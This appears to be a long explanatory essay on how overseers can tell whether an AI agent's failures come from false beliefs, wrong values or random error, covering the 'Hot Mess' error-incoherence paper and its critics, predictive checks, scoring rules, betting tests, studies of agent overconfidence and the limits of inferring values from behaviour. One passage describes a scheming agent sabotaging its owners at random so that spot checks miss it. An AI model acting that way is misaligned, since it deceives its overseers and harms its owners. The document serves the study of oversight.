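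The overseer also has to score the agent's decisions, not their results. The misinformed agent from the database decision runs the change every time, and 10% of its runs lose data. If only a data loss counts as a failure, its success rate is 90% and its error incoherence is 0.90, even though its decision never varies. Waiting was the right decision at a true risk of 10%, and if running the change counts as the failure, the agent's error incoherence is 0.

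### Rare but deliberate acts

Because the score follows the failure rate, it counts a rare act as variance even if the act was deliberate. An agent that meant to sabotage its owners might do so at random in one run out of 20, so that spot checks would usually miss it. Its error incoherence would be 0.95, the same as if it had made an accidental mistake in one run out of 20. A commenter on the paper pointed out that random choice is often the best policy against an opponent. A very capable agent might well vary its actions on purpose for this reason.

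The agent doesn't need to be scheming, either. Suppose the reckless agent estimates the risk at 25% in 95 runs out of 100 and at the true figure of 10% in the other five. Because it weights the loss of the data at only 100, it computes an expected loss of 25 in the 95 runs and waits, since the loss from waiting is 20. In the other five it computes an expected loss of 10 and runs the change. Those five runs fail, even though they are the only ones in which its estimate is correct. The failures look random, with a score of 0.95, but the agent's weight was wrong in all 100 runs. With the owners' weight of 1,000, it would have waited every time.

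### Findings on length, size and ensembling

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were leading models in mid-2025, and the Qwen3 family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included multiple-choice questions from GPQA, which tests scientific reasoning, and MMLU, which tests general knowledge. They also included 500 programming problems from SWE-bench, which checks an agent's code with automatic tests, and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. The researchers ran each question or problem at least 30 times. For multiple-choice questions, their main measure used logarithms of the answer probabilities instead of squared error.

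The most consistent finding was that, on every type of task, error incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models also reason for longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts at the same question, split at the median length. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but error incoherence was substantially higher in the long attempts. Giving models a larger reasoning budget, however, slightly lowered error incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

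The findings on model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors on easy MMLU questions became more consistent, while their errors on the hardest questions became somewhat less consistent, though this second trend was noisy. Errors on the hardest questions also became less consistent in Gemma 3, another family of open models, but not in Llama 3. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models, from 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a step-by-step procedure for minimizing a mathematical function. Larger models came closer to the minimum, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of their error.

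Hägele and colleagues tested ensembling, which means combining several answers to the same question, on o4-mini. They took 320 answers per GPQA question and averaged the answer probabilities in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in proportion to 1/*E*, where *E* is the group size, while the bias stayed the same.

A majority vote has a similar effect when the agent is usually right. Suppose the overseer asks an agent three times whether to run the change, before anything happens, and follows the majority. If the agent chooses wrongly 5% of the time, the vote is wrong 0.7% of the time, but if the agent chooses wrongly 95% of the time, the vote is wrong 99.3% of the time. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) notes that agreement between runs also raises confidence in an error that the agent makes systematically.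 Voting doesn't help once an agent has started to act, because actions such as deleting a database can't be combined the way answers can.

### The dispute over the Hot Mess paper

Based on these results, Hägele and colleagues expected failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM (2026) objected that the experiments don't support this prediction.

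RobertM mainly argues that bias caused by a lack of ability differs from bias caused by an unwanted goal. The smallest models in the imitation experiment missed the minimum because they could not follow the procedure, and nobody would say they had a different goal. Hägele and colleagues' analysis supports this distinction. They divide bias into the model's average departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what people intended, and they believe the second part was not meaningful in their tasks. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question 30 times most probably has a false belief about chemistry. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how often wrong values cause systematic error, because the tasks gave wrong values little chance to appear.

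RobertM also argued that "incoherence" is a misleading name. By this definition, a broken model that always gives the same output is coherent. A model that almost never errs can score close to 1, because the score measures what fraction of the error is random, not how large the error is. Such a model could still be very good at pursuing a goal of its own.

One commenter defended the link to goals by arguing that a capable system with a wrong objective would know which action best served that objective and would keep choosing it. Its failures should therefore be consistent, and scattered failures would be evidence against a fixed wrong goal. The argument is reasonable for an agent that has one best action and no reason to hide. It is much weaker for an agent that gains from being unpredictable, or for one like the reckless agent above, whose constant wrong weight led to failure only when its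 beliefs fell on one side of a threshold.

Question difficulty could also explain the effect of length. Suppose a model always answers nine out of ten easy questions correctly and always gets the tenth wrong. Its error incoherence on that set, measured by squared error, is 0. If it then gets each of ten hard questions right half the time, it scores 0.5 on those. Difficulty has raised the score, and longer reasoning may just accompany it. Comparing attempts at the same question removes differences between questions, but a long argument may be able to lead to more of the available answers than a short one, whichever model writes it. The extra variation could therefore be a property of the questions. Length is still a useful warning to an overseer that an agent's errors may not repeat, but it would be premature to conclude that making the agent reason less would make its errors more consistent.

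Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a further problem in the measure for multiple-choice questions. When each run gives a single letter, the logarithmic version treats the most common answer as almost the whole of the average. If that answer is correct, the bias vanishes and every error counts as variance, however rare. They scored some invented results with the original code:

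| Correct answers out of 9 | Wrong answers | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 8, all the same | 0.125 |
| 4 | 3 of one kind, 2 of another | 0.997 |
| 3 | 3 of one kind, 3 of another | 0.940 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine therefore scores higher than one that answers at random. Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original data, including how often two runs disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. So larger models were more consistent from run to run, even where the share of their error due to variance had risen.

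In the comments under RobertM's post, the paper's team accepted part of the criticism. They said they had measured "cross-sample error-consistency", meaning whether a model makes the same errors in separate runs, and had not studied how few errors a model makes or whether its errors within one run fit together. They also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results implied for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

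In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues replace "incoherence" with "error incoherence" and call the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures, rather than simply evidence. They call the effect of long tasks their most robust finding. In a section on limitations, they now note that the method needs a well-defined target, which makes open-ended goals and hidden objectives hard to measure. They keep the comparison with industrial accidents. These changes address the complaint about the name, but the experiments still can't show whether a systematic error came from a wrong goal.

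### Variation without error, and agents without a stable view

Answers can also vary when nothing has gone wrong. Graham and colleagues describe two causes. A question may be ambiguous, so that the agent settles on different reasonable readings in different runs, as in the shutdown case described earlier. Or the agent may be indifferent between its options. If the risk to the database were exactly 2%, running the change and waiting would each have an expected loss of 20 on the owners' scale, and a sound agent could choose either. An overseer who saw it choose each option half the time would be wrong to look for a fault.

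To exclude these causes, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions with clear answers or high stakes, and asked each model every question 20 times. Another model grouped the answers into positions that one agent couldn't sincerely hold at the same time. Leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code was far less consistent. When asked to describe itself, it gave five incompatible accounts, while the original GPT-4.1 gave the same one every time.

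Attributing a failure to "the agent's values" assumes that the agent has one set of values. If separate runs from the same starting point express contradictory aims, an overseer who reads one transcript can describe the motive only in that run, not the agent's motive in general. Checking several runs first takes little effort and can prevent a long search for a stable motive that doesn't exist.

### What a hundred reruns leave open

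Suppose the overseer reruns four faulty agents 100 times each, at a database where the true risk is 10% and waiting is right.

| Fault | Wrong decisions | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Always puts the risk at 1% | 100 | 0 |
| Always weights the loss at 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Right belief and weight, but an execution error in 5 runs | 5 | 0.95 |
| Weights the loss at 100, with a fluctuating estimate of the risk | 5 | 0.95 |

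When only some runs fail, the overseer can compare them with the successful runs and look for the step where they differ. In the failed runs, the agent with execution errors will have decided to wait and then issued the command anyway. The agent with the fluctuating estimate will have acted on a lower estimate of the risk, which the overseer can see only if the agent wrote it down. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures whether an agent takes similar steps in each run as well as whether it succeeds each time, because two runs can reach the same result through different steps.

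The agents that fail every time offer no such contrast. Repetition shows that their error is systematic, so an occasional slip is a poor explanation. But a false belief and a wrong weight would each produce 100 wrong decisions out of 100, so more identical runs wouldn't help tell them apart. To do that, the overseer has to change something between runs, such as what the agent knows about the risk, or find out what probability the agent had assigned to losing the data.

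## Testing the agent's world model against what happened

Suppose each agent in the database decision writes down its estimate of the risk of data loss before every change, and the true risk is always 10%. The misinformed agent writes 1% each time, and the reckless agent writes 10%. They make the same decisions and lose the data in about one change out of ten, but only the misinformed agent's predictions are wrong.

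Comparing the column of predictions with the column of results is a case of model checking, in which statisticians compare a model's predictions with their observations to find where the model is wrong. In computer science, "statistical model checking" instead means verifying software by simulating many random runs and estimating how often it meets its specification. The model being tested here is the part of the agent's world model that the agent has put into numbers.

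### Recording, simulating and comparing

A check has four steps:

1. Record the agent's probabilities before it acts, to keep hindsight out of them.
2. Choose a test quantity, which is any number that the overseer can work out from the results, such as the total number of failures.
3. Simulate many sets of results on the assumption that the agent's probabilities are true, and work out the test quantity for each set.
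4. See where the real value falls among the simulated ones.

Suppose an agent gives each of 200 database changes a 1% risk of destroying data, and 8 of them do. A computer can simulate the results by making each change fail with a probability of 1% and counting the failures. In 100,000 simulations, the average count is 2, and only about 100 simulations have 8 or more failures. If the agent's estimates were right, the probability of at least 8 failures was therefore about 0.001. A textbook formula gives this figure when every risk is the same, but simulation is more useful when the risks differ or the test quantity is complicated.

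The 0.001 figure is a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the agent's numbers are correct. It is not the probability that they are correct, which also depends on a prior. The simulation treats the 200 changes as independent, so it overstates the evidence against those numbers if a single power cut caused all eight failures.

### A fault that the total hides

Now suppose the agent makes 1,000 changes, gives each a 1% risk, and 10 fail. The total matches the agent's estimate, so an overseer who checked only the total would find no error. But 100 of the changes were on an older type of server, and 8 of the 10 failures happened there. If the risk were 1% everywhere, the probability of 8 or more failures in those 100 changes would be about 1 in 120,000. The failure rate was 8% on the older servers and 0.2% on the others. Since the owners' limit is 2%, the agent should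 have waited before each change to an older server.

*Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2010) describes a similar discovery. Gelman and his co-workers had modelled how income affects voting in the United States, letting each state lean left or right but assuming that income had the same effect in every state. When they plotted the survey data against the model's predictions, the predictions did not fit. Rich and poor voters differed far more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. The pattern of the misfit suggested that the effect of income varied by state, which nobody had proposed beforehand.

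To choose what to test, an overseer can use the advice of Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996) in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*. They recommend testing quantities that matter for the model's intended use, and mention models that give poor estimates of a population's total but can give excellent estimates of its median. For the database agent, the quantities that matter are those that could change its decision from "run the change" to "wait", such as the type of server.

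### Calibration and scoring rules

An agent is calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. To measure this, the overseer groups the agent's predictions by stated probability and compares each probability with how often the events in that group happened. The agent that made 1,000 changes is perfectly calibrated, because it gave a 1% chance of failure every time and 1% of the changes failed. But an agent can be calibrated just by always stating the average rate, even if it can't tell a dangerous case from a safe one.

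A scoring rule takes this ability into account by giving each prediction a penalty that depends on the probability stated and on what happened. The best-known is the Brier score. Count a failure as 1 and a safe change as 0, take the difference between the stated probability and the result, square it, and average over all predictions. The Brier score is "proper", which means that a forecaster minimises its expected penalty by stating the probability it really believes. If it believes *q* and states *p*, the expected penalty is

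*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

and this is lowest when *p* = *q*. Without the square, the rule would not be proper. An agent that believes the risk is 10% would expect a penalty of 0.18 for saying so and only 0.10 for saying 0%. An overseer who trained agents with that rule would be teaching them to keep quiet about small risks.

The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and it is much more sensitive than the Brier score to errors about rare events. For example, a rival to the agent above might give the older servers a risk of 8% and the others 0.2%. The agent's Brier score is 0.0099 and the rival's is 0.0094. These are close because the squares of small probabilities are tiny. Their logarithmic scores are further apart, at 0.056 and 0.042. However, a single failure that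 an agent had given a probability of zero earns it an infinite penalty, whatever the rest of its record looks like.

### Prior and posterior predictive checks

So far the agent has stated one fixed number. It may instead be unsure of the failure rate, in which case its world model has two parts: a belief about the rate, p(θ), and the probability of any set of results *y* given the rate, p(*y* given θ). Box (1980), in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness*, pointed out that such a model can be factored in another way:

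p(*y*, θ) = p(*y*) × p(θ given *y*)

The last factor is the posterior, which is the belief about the rate after updating on the results. Box used it for estimation. The factor p(*y*) averages the predictions over every rate the agent thought possible before seeing any results, and Box used it to criticise the model. Comparing the real results with p(*y*) is called a prior predictive check.

*An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (Box, 1982) gives an example. Someone expects a success rate of about 20%, with the confidence that 20 earlier trials might give, then runs 10 more. Three successes would be unremarkable, because results at least as improbable have a total probability of 0.42. For eight successes that probability is 0.0013, which casts doubt on the original belief. Box noted that the posterior alone would not reveal the conflict, because it combines the old belief with the new data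 even when the two are plainly incompatible.

*Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician* (Rubin, 1984) formally defined a second method, the posterior predictive check, which Gelman and colleagues later extended. The statistician draws a rate from the posterior (the updated belief), simulates a new set of results at that rate, calculates the test quantity, and repeats. If the real results look unlike the simulated ones, the model fails to describe the data even after being fitted to them.

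An overseer can reach opposite conclusions about the 200 changes depending on which belief the check uses. For example, an agent might be unsure of the failure rate, as if it had seen one failure in 100 earlier changes.

| Belief under test | Failures expected in 200 changes | Probability of 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is exactly 1% | 2 | 0.001 |
| The risk is around 1%, as if from one failure in 100 changes | 2 | 0.04 |
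| The same uncertain belief, updated on the 200 results | 6 | 0.28 |

The uncertain agent made a smaller error than the certain one because it had allowed for a higher rate. The updated belief passes easily, but only because the agent has now learned from the eight failures. To judge the decisions the agent made before those failures, the overseer needs a prior predictive check, which tests the belief the agent held at the time.

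A posterior check tests whether this kind of model could ever fit. The total number of failures is a poor test quantity for this, because updating has already pulled the model towards the observed total. Some statisticians object that posterior checks use the data twice and so have little power to detect errors. Gelman replies in *Gelman at the PSA* (2016) that low power in a check just means the model fits that aspect of the data almost automatically. The overseer can then check a different aspect. For example, a model with a single failure rate for all servers would still fail a posterior check on the older ones.

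Prior checks can be too severe. In an example from Gelman and colleagues, 100 measurements average 5.1 and the largest is 8.1. In the model, they scatter around an unknown mean with a standard deviation of 1, and a deliberately vague prior lets that mean lie anywhere within 100,000 of zero. In the posterior check, 15% of simulations have a maximum above 8.1, so the observed maximum is unremarkable. In the prior check, 8.1 is absurdly small, although the vague prior has almost no effect on the estimate of the mean. Gelman and colleagues explain that the prior is treated as "an outmoded first guess" in the posterior check, but is taken seriously as a description of the world in the prior check. That severity is a nuisance for a statistician who chose the prior for convenience, but an overseer who wants to know whether the agent's own prior was any good has more reason to welcome it.

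### Betting against the agent

An overseer who calculates a p-value after every run, and stops at the first one below 5%, will eventually find one even if the agent's probabilities are perfect. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (Shafer 2019, a working version of an article published in 2021) proposes a test without this problem. The overseer bets imaginary money at the odds implied by the agent's probabilities. If those probabilities are right, no betting strategy has an expected gain, so a large profit is evidence against them.

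If the agent says the risk is 1% and the overseer bets that it is 4%, each failure multiplies the overseer's money by 0.04/0.01 = 4, and each safe change multiplies it by 0.96/0.99, or about 0.97. If the agent is right, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × (0.96/0.99) = 1, so the bet is fair. The overseer stakes all the money again on each new change, so the product of the multipliers so far is the likelihood ratio of a 4% risk against a 1% risk. If the agent is right, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 times the original stake is at most 1 in 20, however often the overseer checks. This holds even if the changes aren't independent, as long as the agent states a new probability before each one based on what has happened so far.

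These are the results of three such bets on the 200 changes with 8 failures.

| Risk the overseer bets on | Gain from 8 failures | Reduction from 192 safe changes | Final multiple of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | × 256 | ÷ 7 | 36 |
| 4% | × 65,536 | ÷ 368 | 178 |
| 10% | × 100 million | ÷ 89 million | 1.1 |

The bet on 10% gains most from each failure, but it loses 9% of its money at each of the 192 safe changes. It would have paid well if there had been about 20 failures. With 8, a 10% risk describes the results about as badly as a 1% risk does. The probability of 8 failures or fewer is 0.0014 if the risk is 10%, and the probability of 8 or more is 0.0010 if it is 1%. A final multiple near 1 does not mean that the agent was right. Shafer advises trying a rather different bet the next time. He also suggests working out beforehand what a bet should earn if its alternative is true. The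 bet on 10% should have grown to about 3.5 trillion times its starting money, so a multiple of 1.1 is strong evidence against a 10% risk.

The overseer has to choose the bet before seeing the results, when nobody could have known that the failure rate would be exactly 4%. An overseer who had divided the stake equally between 2%, 4% and 10% would have finished with 72 times the original amount, which is still very good evidence. Greenland (2021), in *There are natural scores*, objects that there are countless possible bets and that researchers need a reason related to their study's goals for choosing a particular one. The owners' 2% limit provides such a reason, since the overseer mainly needs to detect risks above it.

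Betting and the logarithmic score are the same measure in different units, because the logarithm of the final multiple is the difference between the two forecasters' total penalties. In the example with the older servers, a difference of 0.014 per change over 1,000 changes would have multiplied a stake on the rival forecaster by about a million.

### When every hypothesis on the list is false

An agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule after every result still needs checks, because the rule only moves probability among the hypotheses the agent already has. Suppose an agent thinks that the risk is either 1% or 10%, with even odds, when it is really 4%. After 200 changes and 8 failures, it gives 47% probability to the lower figure and 53% to the higher. The agent appears to need more data, but both of its hypotheses fail a predictive check.

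More data would make the problem worse. After 10,000 changes at a true risk of 4%, there is about an 88% chance that the agent will favour one of its two hypotheses by more than 1,000 to 1, and it is about equally likely to favour either one. If it settles on 1%, it will keep running changes whose real expected loss is 40, twice the loss from waiting. Gelman and Shalizi explain that when all the hypotheses are false, updating concentrates belief on whichever comes closest to predicting the data, and when two are equally close, belief can swing between them forever. They write that the truth must be "always already partially believed before it can become known", so this agent can't learn by updating that the risk is 4%.

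Box illustrated this with three models whose probabilities, given some data, are 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. The third model's probability would fall to about 0.001 if someone added a fourth that nobody had thought of and that was a thousand times more probable than the other three together.

Adding an entry for "none of the above" doesn't solve the problem, because to update on it the agent would need the probability of the results under a hypothesis that has no content. Gelman and Shalizi note that whatever figure the agent used could greatly change the other probabilities. A predictive check needs no rival hypothesis. Gelman and colleagues argue that one can reject a model without having a better one, just as a shopper can refuse a defective product even when it is the only one on the shelf, though some statisticians hold that one should never do this.

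The overseer's list of explanations can also be incomplete. The earlier calculation after one loss left out execution errors. If the agent had named the wrong database by mistake, Bayes' rule would still have divided all the probability among a sound decision, a false belief and wrong values.

### From misfit to its source

A failed check shows that something in the model is wrong, but usually not what. Gelman and colleagues describe a brain scan that recorded about six million gamma rays in 22,464 bins. On a standard measure of misfit, anything above about 23,000 would have been too large to be due to chance, and the best image they could find scored 30,000. The score didn't show whether the fault was in the description of the scanner, the corrections to the counts, the assumption that the counts were independent, or the division of a continuous image into pixels. In another example, they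 compared two measures of misfit to see whether the fault was in the prior or the rest of the model. The comparison suggested it was in the prior, but they said the method needed further study.

The 8 failures in 200 changes leave similar questions. The agent may have underestimated the risk on every server or only on some, or it may have ignored a common cause. It may also have acted on a different figure from the one in its log, and an overseer can't check that from the log. To narrow down the explanations, the overseer would normally group the failures by server, time of day, script used, and so on.

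The more divisions the overseer tries, the more likely one is to look significant by chance. With 20 independent divisions that are unrelated to the failures, and a 5% threshold for each, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The overseer can correct for this simply by multiplying each p-value by the number of divisions tried. The result for the older servers would still be significant after 100 divisions, because the correction would raise its p-value only to about 0.0008.

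A correction for multiple comparisons doesn't work if nobody knows how many patterns the investigators would have noticed. After a disaster, people study the case in detail and find that it involved, say, an old server on a Friday with an expired credential. An overseer can use the incident to form a suspicion, but should then write down the test and apply it only to changes other than the one that failed.

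### What a passed check is worth

Gelman and Shalizi take the idea of a severe test from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A severe test is one that would probably have detected an error if there were one, and passing a test is good evidence only if the test was severe. Suppose the agent has predicted a 1% failure rate, and the overseer of the 200 changes decides in advance to raise an alarm at 6 or more failures.

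| True risk | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% |
| 2% | 21% |
| 4% | 81% |
| 10% | over 99.9% |

If the test raises no alarm, the overseer can rule out a true risk of 10% and should doubt one of 4%. But if the true risk were 2%, double what the agent believed, the test would miss it about four times out of five.

Estimates of rare events are harder to test. Suppose an agent puts the risk of some disaster at 1 in 10,000 per change when it is really 1 in 1,000. The chance of getting through 200 changes without a disaster is 98% at the agent's estimate and 82% at the true risk, so a clean record is only weak evidence that the estimate is right. At the true risk, the chance of a clean record falls below 5% only after about 3,000 changes.

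An event that precedes the disaster and happens more often than it does can be a better test of the agent's world model. In the earlier version of the database decision, a warning appears partway through some changes. The misinformed agent expected a warning 2% of the time, but the true figure was 20%. Twenty changes would therefore produce about four warnings. If the agent's figure were right, the probability of four or more would be 0.0006. The overseer could discover the false belief before any data was lost, provided the agent stopped at the warnings.

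Passing on one kind of case is also little evidence that the agent would pass on another. An agent that predicts very well for test databases may be wrong about live ones, where the errors in the PocketOS and July 2026 cases did their damage. Even a severe test of an agent's predictions doesn't measure its values, so the reckless agent, whose estimate is correct, would pass every check in this section.

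### How well language-model agents predict their own success

Researchers have recently begun running such checks on language-model agents, mostly by asking for the probability that the agent will complete a task. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that requires changes across several files. Other copies of each model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work. These copies could read the code but not run tests.

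Besides average confidence, the researchers measured discrimination, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Average estimate after the work | Actual success rate | Discrimination before the work | Discrimination after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
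| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The estimated chances of success were far too high and only slightly better than chance at separating successes from failures. Seeing the finished work did not make the estimates better at this and may have made them worse, though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution raises the model's confidence. One copy's estimate was 45% beforehand, because of uncertainty about a technical name, and 82% after it read a neat solution that turned out to be wrong. Estimates made during the work fell as it went on (from 58% to 17% for Claude), but by about as much for successes as for failures.

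Asking the models to look for bugs first reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. For GPT, this lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions alike. A standard statistical rescaling of the original estimates did much better, cutting the average calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding request. An overseer can correct a constant bias with this kind of arithmetic, but it can't help a model tell which of its solutions are wrong.

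Later studies found the same bias in other models and other kinds of work. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chance of completing command-line tasks from the description alone. The average estimate exceeded the success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, 22 for the small model Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set of tasks, the models lowered their estimates too little, and the gaps grew by 2 or 3 points. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents on long tasks were even more overconfident. Halfway through, their average confidence was 77% and their success rate was 31%. Three ways of asking for the estimate all gave the same pattern, and the estimates did little to predict failure until close to the end.

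The most extreme result comes from mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a leading model estimated its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The estimates averaged 62%, which implies about 54 successes, but the model resolved 9. If its estimates were right and the outcomes were independent, the probability of 9 or fewer successes would be about 10⁻²⁴. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by answering 50% every time. The estimates were still useful for ranking the problems, with a discrimination of 0.71, higher than any of the programming agents achieved.

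Training can help to some extent. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), researchers rewarded a small agent for stating confidence that matched its eventual results in text-based games. The agent learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, without becoming worse at them, but it did not learn to tell which of several attempts at the same task would fail. A database agent with the same limitation might know that changes to old servers are dangerous but not notice that tonight's change was going wrong.

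These studies measure predictions of success, and most failed programming tasks harm nobody, so the bias may be larger or smaller for risks such as data loss. Still, they give an overseer reason to set a fairly high prior on false beliefs when an agent's plan goes wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) provides more direct evidence, because its experiment also let models choose whether to attempt tasks when failure was costly. All the models were overconfident, and many of their decisions were poor. But the decisions were approximately rational given the probabilities the models had stated, so in that experiment the models chose badly because they were misinformed, not because they were reckless.

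## Why behaviour alone does not separate beliefs from values

Suppose the overseer gives an agent the database decision many times and varies only the loss from waiting. The agent runs the change when that loss is 20 and waits when it is 5. By trying values in between, the overseer finds that the agent switches at 10, so its expected loss from running the change must be 10. The misinformed agent reaches this figure from a 1% chance of losing 1,000, and the reckless agent from a 10% chance of losing 100. Because both switch at the same point, the overseer can't use this experiment to tell them apart.

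Many other experiments fail in the same way. If a partial backup halves the loss from a failed change, each agent's expected loss falls to 5. If the job covers two such databases, each agent's expected loss rises to 20. These variations rescale the product of probability and loss, which is the same for both agents. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Here the product is identifiable, but the probability and the loss are not separately identifiable.

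### Savage's theory and state-dependent utility

Choices between gambles with known odds reveal an agent's values. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) sets out the theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's preferences between such gambles meet four consistency conditions, the agent ranks them as if by expected utility, where utility is value, or loss with the sign reversed. Its choices then determine its utilities, except for the zero point and the unit. In the 1950s the statistician Leonard Savage treated the odds as unknown too, and derived both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences among actions.

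This is consistent with the result above because Savage's agent has a much richer set of choices. Suppose a perfectly reliable test can reveal whether the change would destroy this database, but causes a delay with a loss of 9. An agent that tests first will run the change if the result is good and wait if it is bad. The misinformed agent expects this plan to lose 9 + 1% × 20 = 9.2. That is less than 10, so it tests. The reckless agent expects to lose 9 + 10% × 20 = 11, so it skips the test and runs the change.

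If the overseer varied the price of the test, the misinformed agent would pay up to 9.8 and the reckless agent up to 8. Subtracting each of these prices from 10 and dividing by 20 gives the agent's believed risk, which is 1% for the misinformed agent and 10% for the reckless one. Behaviour then separates the two agents, but only on the assumption that a delay is equally bad for the agent whether or not the database is dangerous.

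Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990) showed in *State-Dependent Utilities* that the probabilities Savage's method derives depend on this assumption, because they are unique only relative to a choice of what counts as a constant outcome. Without that choice, one can multiply the probability of a state by some factor and divide every loss in that state by the same factor. Each product of probability and loss stays the same, so every decision does too. The table applies this to the misinformed agent.

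| Agent | What the change would do | Believed probability | Loss from running it | Loss from waiting | Loss from testing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformed | Destroy the data | 1% | 1,000 | 20 | 29 |
| Misinformed | No harm | 99% | 0 | 20 | 9 |
| State-dependent | Destroy the data | 10% | 100 | 2 | 2.9 |
| State-dependent | No harm | 90% | 0 | 22 | 9.9 |

Both agents expect to lose 10 by running the change, 20 by waiting and 9.2 by testing first. They would agree on any other option too, even though one believes the risk is 1% and the other 10%. The state-dependent agent cares less about delay when the database is fragile. This is a little odd but not absurd, since the agent may expect the owners to rebuild a fragile database anyway.

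The same problem arises if we ask the agent for its probability. The Brier score rewards an honest answer only if the agent wants a low penalty and minds the penalty equally in every state. If the state-dependent agent weights the penalty across states as it weights delay, its best answer is 1%, even though it believes the probability is 10%.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores an agent's actions, and the agent learns a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from the policy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list three sources of ambiguity. A reward that is the same for every action makes all behaviour optimal, so it is consistent with any policy. Multiplying a reward by a positive number does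 not change which actions are optimal. And two rewards that differ in more than scale may make the same actions optimal in the environment where the observer watched the agent.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, measured how much an agent's behaviour leaves undetermined about its reward function when it chooses better actions more often than worse ones, but not always. With 10 situations and 2 actions, a reward function consists of 20 numbers. The policy gives only one probability per situation, so 10 of the 20 remain free. They proved that whatever long-term values an observer assigns to the situations, exactly one reward function fits both those values and the observed policy. The ambiguity arises because an action may be attractive in itself or for what it leads to. An agent that keeps making backups may have learned to like making them,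 or may expect them to prevent a loss.

That count assumes that the observer and the agent both know how actions change the situation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of methods from economics and machine learning, also counts the agent's beliefs and its discounting of the future as unknown. By the survey's formula, the same small problem then has 211 unknown numbers and still only 10 observed ones.

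### Any reward fits any policy

All of this work assumes that the agent pursues its reward reasonably well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They wrote about learning what humans want, but their argument applies to any agent.

They describe an agent by a reward and a planner. The planner turns the reward into a policy, and it includes the agent's skill, biases and false beliefs. The misinformed agent combines a weight of 1,000 with a planner that uses a probability of 1%, and the reckless agent combines a weight of 100 with a planner that uses 10%. An observer sees only the policy, which is the same for both agents.

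The first theorem in their paper has a one-line proof. For any policy and any reward, we can define a planner that returns that policy whatever reward it receives. This planner, paired with the reward, produces the policy, so knowing the policy doesn't rule out that reward. More observation doesn't help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

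Armstrong and Mindermann construct three "degenerate" pairs of planner and reward that fit any policy. For an agent that runs the change whenever waiting would lose more than 10, the first pair sets the reward to zero everywhere, and the agent follows its rule without wanting anything. The second gives a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else, so a planner that takes the most rewarding action reproduces the agent's behaviour. The third reverses both the planner and the reward of the second, so the agent dislikes everything it does and always picks the worst option.

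The same reversal works on any explanation of an agent's behaviour. The behaviour of a careful agent that protects the data also fits an agent that wants to destroy the data but is consistently wrong about how.

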